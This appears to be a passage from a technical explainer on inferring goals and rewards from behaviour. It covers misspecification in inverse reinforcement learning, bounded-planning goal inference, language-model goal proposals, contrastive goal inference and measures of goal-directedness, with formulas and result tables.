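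Another response is to learn the planner from data. If an observer first watches people pursue goals she already knows, she can learn how they make mistakes and then apply that knowledge to goals she doesn't know. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical challenges. The approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes on tasks where the observer knows their goals as on tasks where she doesn't.

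### Which errors the inference can survive

Every model of human behaviour is wrong in some respect, so Skalse and Abate ask which errors seriously distort the inferred reward. To answer this, they need a measure of how different two rewards are, and numerical distance is unsuitable. The odd tastes in the table are numerically far from minus one per minute but equivalent to it at the fork, while rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 for the same act are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate therefore use distances that put an upper limit on how badly an agent could do under one reward by optimising the other.

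They find that the standard models tolerate some errors but are highly sensitive to others. A wrong beta is tolerable because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

An observer can also be wrong about the form of the noise. Suppose she assumes a softmax over $Q^*$, but the agent picks the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random, however bad the mistake. She will misjudge how much better the best action is. But she will still correctly infer that the most likely action in each state is the best one, so the reward she infers has the right optimal policy in that environment. This argument doesn't apply to an observer who assumes soft values, because she infers that the most likely action has the highest soft value, which also depends on the number of later options.

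An error in the discount factor is much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight one can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward, and the formula for $r$ shows how. Suppose the agent's discount factor is $\gamma$ and the observer believes it is $\gamma'$. Every reward she might infer has the form

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma' \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

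To see what this reward recommends to an agent with the true discount factor, rewrite it with $\gamma$ in place of $\gamma'$. The result is a reward that fits the agent correctly, plus an error term:

$$(\gamma - \gamma') \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The behaviour does not limit $v$, so the error can be arbitrarily large. If the true discount factor is 0.99, the observer assumes 0.98, and $v$ is 1,000 in one state and zero elsewhere, the inferred reward contains a spurious bonus of 10 for entering that state. If $v$ is a million, the bonus is 10,000. A wrong belief about the transition probabilities causes a similar error, because the shaping term then averages $v$ over next states with the wrong probabilities.

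This is a worst case over all the rewards that fit. An observer who always reported the log-probabilities would have $v = 0$ and no error term, but her reward would be useless on new roads. The theorem matters most when a reward must carry over to new settings, because separating rewards from values requires the correct discount factor and transitions. Ambiguity and a wrong model therefore make each other worse.

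Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard assumptions. They also cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), who used many models from behavioural psychology and confirmed that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrink as the model improves, so improving it is worthwhile even if no model will ever be exact.

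Discounting is a particular worry because experiments suggest that people don't discount the way the standard models require. Those models multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Hyperbolic discounting, which often fits human choices better, multiplies it by $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows the consequence in an example with $k = 1$. A person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for +30. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so she buys. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home instead.

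Under the standard model, with any discount factor, buying a membership and going home is worth −1, and going home straight away is worth 0. An observer who uses that model must treat the purchase as a mistake or conclude that the person likes owning memberships. The 2025 paper proves that even an observer who knows how such a person discounts generally can't identify the correct optimal policy from her behaviour. For example, a person who foresaw her own change of mind would never buy the membership, so she would behave just like someone with no wish to exercise.

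## Goal inference after maximum entropy, 2020 to 2026

The misspecification theorems show that a wrong model of behaviour can badly distort an inferred reward, so an observer has good reason to model people's planning more realistically. This is easier when there are only a few candidate goals, because a method that fits 360 million reward parameters needs a recursion simple enough to run over and over. Since 2020, some researchers have built more realistic models of planning, and others have used language models or trained networks to consider goals that nobody listed in advance.

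### An agent that plans a little at a time

Baker's observers assumed that the agent had worked out the value of every action in every square of the maze. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, replaced this with an agent that searches ahead for a while, follows the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search algorithm is A*, which ranks each state $s$ by

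$$f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting there and $h(s,g)$ is a quick estimate of the distance left to goal $g$. The estimate may ignore obstacles such as locked doors. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest $f$ next. This agent chooses the next state with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta f)$, and it stops after exploring a random number of states, 38 on average in the main experiments.

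The softmax now applies to the agent's search for a plan instead of its actions. The agent follows its plan exactly, but the plan may be bad.

The difference matters most when an attempt fails. In one maze, each key opens one door and then disappears. The agent wants a blue gem and should first collect two more keys, but it walks past them and uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem. It then can't reach any gem. Under a softmax over $Q^*$, opening the door was a mistake whatever the agent wanted. Every later action has the same value, so the posterior stops changing, and in the experiment it kept favouring a red gem. A short search that ignores doors would often produce this plan for the blue gem, so the new model correctly inferred that the agent wanted it.

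### Tracking goals and plans together

The observer now has to consider every plan the agent might have made. When actions have certain outcomes, the posterior is

$$P(g \mid o_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g) \sum_{\text{plans}} \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)\,P(o_{\tau+1} \mid s_{\tau+1})$$

where $p_\tau$ is the agent's plan at step $\tau$, $s_{\tau+1}$ is the state that following it leads to, and $o_{\tau+1}$ is what the observer sees. There are far too many plans to add up, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter, which represents the posterior by a set of weighted guesses. Each guess, or particle, contains a goal and a plan. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, works as follows:

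1. Draw goals from the prior, with about ten particles for each possible goal, and give every particle an empty plan and the same weight.
2. At each step, check whether each particle's plan covers the current state. If not, run a new limited search from there. Then take the planned action.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given where the particle's agent now is.
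4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights. Optionally, change some of them by proposing a goal near the agent's present position, or by replanning from around the time when the particle's path departed from the real one.
5. Add up the weights for each goal and rescale them to get the posterior.

The observer plans only when a particle needs it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole MDP for every goal in advance. But the experiments allowed for errors of about a quarter of a square in the observed position, so a particle whose agent is one square away from the real one gets about 3,000 times less weight than one in the right place. With ten particles for a goal, the observer can drop the right goal because none of its sampled plans matched the agent's path. The optional changes in step 4 can recover it, but they are hard to tune, and the main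 speed tests didn't use them.

### Accuracy and speed

The tests covered four kinds of problem. A taxi collects and delivers a passenger, an agent looks for gems in a maze with doors and keys, another stacks lettered blocks into one of five words, and an intruder attacks up to ten servers in one of 20 ways. For comparison, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran Bayesian IRL with a short list of goals, computing a softmax over $Q^*$ for each. Ordinary value iteration often failed to converge, so they updated up to 250,000 randomly sampled states. They also tried an "oracle" version that was given the states the test paths would visit, which no real observer could know in advance.

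The table gives the percentage of trials in which the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the path, with the average computing time per observed step in brackets.

| Problem | Goals | States | Plan search | Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
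| Block words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Intrusion | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

Bayesian IRL did no better than chance on the gems and the intrusions because its planner had not converged. Where the planner worked, in the taxi problem and in the oracle version, the older likelihood was more accurate at this point in the path. The main advantage of plan search here is therefore computational. The running times are only a rough guide, since the two methods ran on different computers in different programming languages, but plan search also visited far fewer states (about 2,100 in the gem problem, compared with 250,000 for Bayesian IRL).

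Plan search usually gave the true goal a higher probability than the oracle did, averaging 0.83 against 0.29 halfway through the block-word paths. Part of this gap comes from the settings. With a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and a beta of 1, the softmax makes a step towards the goal at most about 1.2 times as probable as a step away from it, compared with 7.4 times in the corridor example. With a larger beta, Bayesian IRL would have given one goal a high probability sooner.

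The most accurate method was an older one, plan recognition as planning. It completes the observed actions with the best plan from there, and gives the whole path the weight $\exp(-\beta(|p| - |p^*|))$, where $|p|$ is the length of the path and $|p^*|$ that of the best plan for the goal. This is the path formula of MaxEnt IRL with only the largest term kept in $Z$. After three quarters of the path, the method was right every time except on the imperfect gem paths, where it was right 83 per cent of the time. But it has to plan again for every goal at every step, which took over five minutes per step on the intrusions. It also can't explain a failed attempt, because it assumes that the agent can still reach its goal.

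Bounded planning has better support as a model of human observers. Eight people (five, according to the supplement) judged an agent's goal at several points on ten gem paths, six of which were poor or failed attempts. The correlation with their average judgements was 0.89 for plan search and 0.51 for oracle Bayesian IRL. When the agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed, people and plan search immediately switched to the blue gem as the likely goal, while Bayesian IRL treated the turn as a few more random errors.

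There is less evidence about human agents. The imperfect test paths came from the same model of limited search that the algorithm assumes, with the same settings. When five people solved the problems themselves, the algorithm ranked their true goal first 79 per cent of the time for gems and 73 per cent for block words. It did well, but the study doesn't report Bayesian IRL's results on the same data.

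*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) went back to a softmax over solved action values but treated beta as unknown, which is possible because each step has a fixed cost. Its observer watches an agent in eight trials, infers the agent's beta and preferences among objects, and judges whether the agent's behaviour in a ninth is surprising. In the test of preferences, the observer picked the more plausible of two possible ninth trials 99.7 per cent of the time. The best of three neural networks trained on the same benchmark scored 48.3 per cent, about the same as guessing.

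### Goals that nobody listed

All these observers choose from a fixed list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) lets the list grow by generating new candidates from what the observer sees. Suppose someone puts the block "i" on top of "n" and "k", which suggests the word "pink". If she then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, the letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but someone spelling it would not have covered the block she needed next. The method therefore uses cues such as word completions only to propose goals, and then reweights the proposals by inverse planning.

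Language models can propose goals in many more settings. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a language model suggests goals, each made of an action and an object, based on a description of the scene and of the goals already completed or rejected. The system collects several suggestions in parallel and gives more initial weight to goals that come up more often. It then updates the weights by comparing the person's joystick movements with the direction the robot would move to help with each goal. Bad suggestions soon lose their weight, but the system can't infer the true goal if the language model never suggests it.

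Other systems use the language model for the likelihood too. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has it predict what a person would do under each candidate goal and compare the predictions with what the person did. GOOD, a baseline in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), has the model play a user with each goal in turn and updates a posterior from the conversation. Both methods avoid computing a policy for every goal, but the observer no longer knows what the likelihood assumes about mistakes and has no beta to inspect or adjust.

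Some methods leave out the separate calculation. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model with the goals and the observed actions to get scores that add up to one. Scores can add up to one without following from Bayes' rule, so their accuracy needs testing case by case. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to produce hypotheses about a person's goals and beliefs, with a probability for each hypothesis, because there may be infinitely many and planning for each one takes too much computation.

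### A maximum-entropy model with one reward per goal

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, bring the two traditions together. They keep the MaxEnt IRL objective but allow only rewards that correspond to reaching some state $g$. The reward for a step is $1-\gamma$ times the probability that it leads to $g$. With rewards restricted in this way, fitting a reward to a demonstration $\zeta$ becomes goal inference:

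$$P(g \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \log Z_g\Big)$$

Each goal has its own partition function, which corrects for how easy the goal is. A path that earns a lot of reward for $g$ is weak evidence for $g$ if most other paths do too.

Leaving out this correction can lead to the wrong goal. Wantlin and colleagues show this with two states. In the first, an agent can stay put or try to leave, and trying works half the time. It can never leave the second. If the agent always tries to leave and the discount factor is 0.5, it spends two thirds of its discounted time in the first state and one third in the second. The forward–backward method, an earlier approach, rewards states according to how much the agent visits them, so it infers that the agent prefers the first state and produces a policy that stays there. But under a softmax over $Q^*$ with beta at 1, each attempt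 to leave is about 1.5 times as probable if the agent wants the second state as if it wants the first. The counterexample only works with a discount factor below two thirds. At the more usual 0.99, the agent spends 98 per cent of its discounted time in the second state, and counting visits gives the right goal.

No one can compute $Z_g$ for every goal, so the method learns the posterior from practice. The agent first trains without rewards or demonstrations, repeatedly picking a state it has rarely visited and trying to reach it. A network called a critic learns to match actions with the states that follow them, and the policy uses the critic to learn how to reach each goal. Because the goal of each attempt is known, every attempt is also a labelled example of goal inference. A second network learns from these examples to predict the goal from the path. Given a single demonstration, this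 network infers the goal and the policy pursues it, with no planning or further training.

The paper proves that this training solves the MaxEnt IRL problem, a property it calls consistency. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing a single goal state, that the demonstrator's goals and the practice goals have the same distribution, and that the policy is trained to the optimum. In the experiments the two distributions differ, because the practice goals are rarely visited states. The path formula also repeats the 2008 error about luck when outcomes are random, although the practice runs follow the true transition probabilities.

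The goal network multiplies together one prediction for each step, which lets it handle incomplete demonstrations. Wantlin and colleagues argue that this form can represent the true posterior, but their network's Gaussian outputs add another restriction, because a product of Gaussians has only one peak. If the colleague's route fitted both home and the gym, such a network would put her most likely destination somewhere between the two.

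The experiments used simulated robot arms, a four-legged ant and mazes, with up to 2,000 demonstrated goals in each. In every environment, the method earned a larger share of the expert's reward than the forward–backward method, even when the forward–backward method trained on the expert's own data. Once its goals included the speed and position of the body, it was also better than the baselines at imitating ants rewarded for running forwards, jumping or flipping. The results are promising, but the experts for the goal-reaching tasks were policies trained with a closely related algorithm, and each method had only one training run. Taking the last state of the demonstration as the goal was also a strong baseline when the expert stopped at its goal.

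### Does any reward fit?

As in the corridor, a posterior over goals gives no warning when all of them fit badly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the maximum causal entropy model to measure how well a reward predicts behaviour at all. Take a system with policy $\pi$, a reward $U$ and $n$ actions at each step. Its maximum-entropy goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\right]$$

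where $\pi_\beta$ is the softmax policy over the soft values of $U$. The measure is the gain in log probability over a model that picks actions at random, using the beta that predicts best. It is zero for random behaviour. If someone doesn't know the reward, she can take the highest score over a whole class of rewards.

In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. With a reward of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best beta is $\ln 2$, which predicts the 80 per cent exactly. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because beta can be negative. Doubling the reward halves the best beta and leaves the score unchanged, whereas the score would change if the reward were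 put directly into MaxEnt IRL.

Suppose the colleague turns right at the fork every evening. If home were the only goal on an observer's list, Bayes' rule would give it a probability of one. But the right turn is only the second-best way home, so no beta gives that turn a probability above one third under the home goal, and home scores zero. The gym scores $\ln 3$, or 1.10, the highest possible score for one choice among three actions.

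The algorithm adjusts beta until the softmax policy would earn the same average reward as the system does. Each adjustment needs a new round of soft planning, the same inner loop as in MaxEnt IRL. A known reward has a single best score, but if the reward is a neural network, the search may stop before it finds the best reward. This seems to have happened in the experiments, on a 4 by 10 grid beside a cliff. The optimal policy scored 37.8 under the true reward but 34.3 under the best reward the network found, although a large enough class of rewards would contain the true one and so score at least as high.

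The score also depends on how the agent makes mistakes. A policy that took a random action 10 per cent of the time scored 2.4 under the true reward and 26.1 under a fitted one. A softmax assigns low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward, but this agent acted randomly as often near the cliff as anywhere else, which probably explains the low score under the true reward.

MacDermott and colleagues list several limits of their measure. It requires running other policies in the system's environment, which may take too much computation when the environment is large. The score also depends on which variables the reward is allowed to refer to. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little. If the system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure, the score can be misleadingly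 low. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different parts of the environment.

Later work uses the term "goal-directedness" for other measures. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities, so an agent that is bad at measuring can still get full marks if it tries hard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares agents with the optimal policy and finds that they depart from it more on larger and more cluttered grids. Neither measure would treat an incompetent agent and an aimless one alike. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measure exists, because every behavioural measure depends on its assumptions about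 goals and agents. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness does depend on such assumptions, since it always measures a policy against a chosen class of rewards and a softmax.

### Short lists and large rewards

| Study | States | Hypotheses | Form of the answer | How the agent plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 2009 | up to 153 squares | 3 goals | Posterior over goals | Solves the maze, then slips |
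| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2020 | up to about 10³⁰ | 3 to 20 goals | Posterior over goals and plans | Searches briefly, acts, replans |
| Wantlin and colleagues, 2026 | Continuous, 4 to 29 dimensions | Any goal state | Gaussian over goals | Uses a policy learned in practice |
| Pittsburgh taxis, 2008 | Over 300,000 | Rewards with 22 weights | One set of weights | Weighs all paths |
| Google Maps, 2023 | About 200 million | Rewards with 360 million parameters | One reward function | Weighs the next 10 steps, then takes the best path |

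The size of a state space matters less than how much of it the planner can skip. Goal inference could handle the largest state space in the table because plan search, guided by its estimate of the distance to each goal, visited only about 13,000 states in a typical intrusion problem. Fitting a reward to roads, by contrast, requires computing values throughout a region.

Goal inference still has the advantage of producing a posterior, but that posterior covers only the goals considered, and a small set of particles or a single Gaussian approximates it crudely. The bounded planner is also a more believable model of a person than a planner that weighs every path to the destination. But it has been tried on plans from five people, while Google's simpler model was fitted to 110 million real trips.
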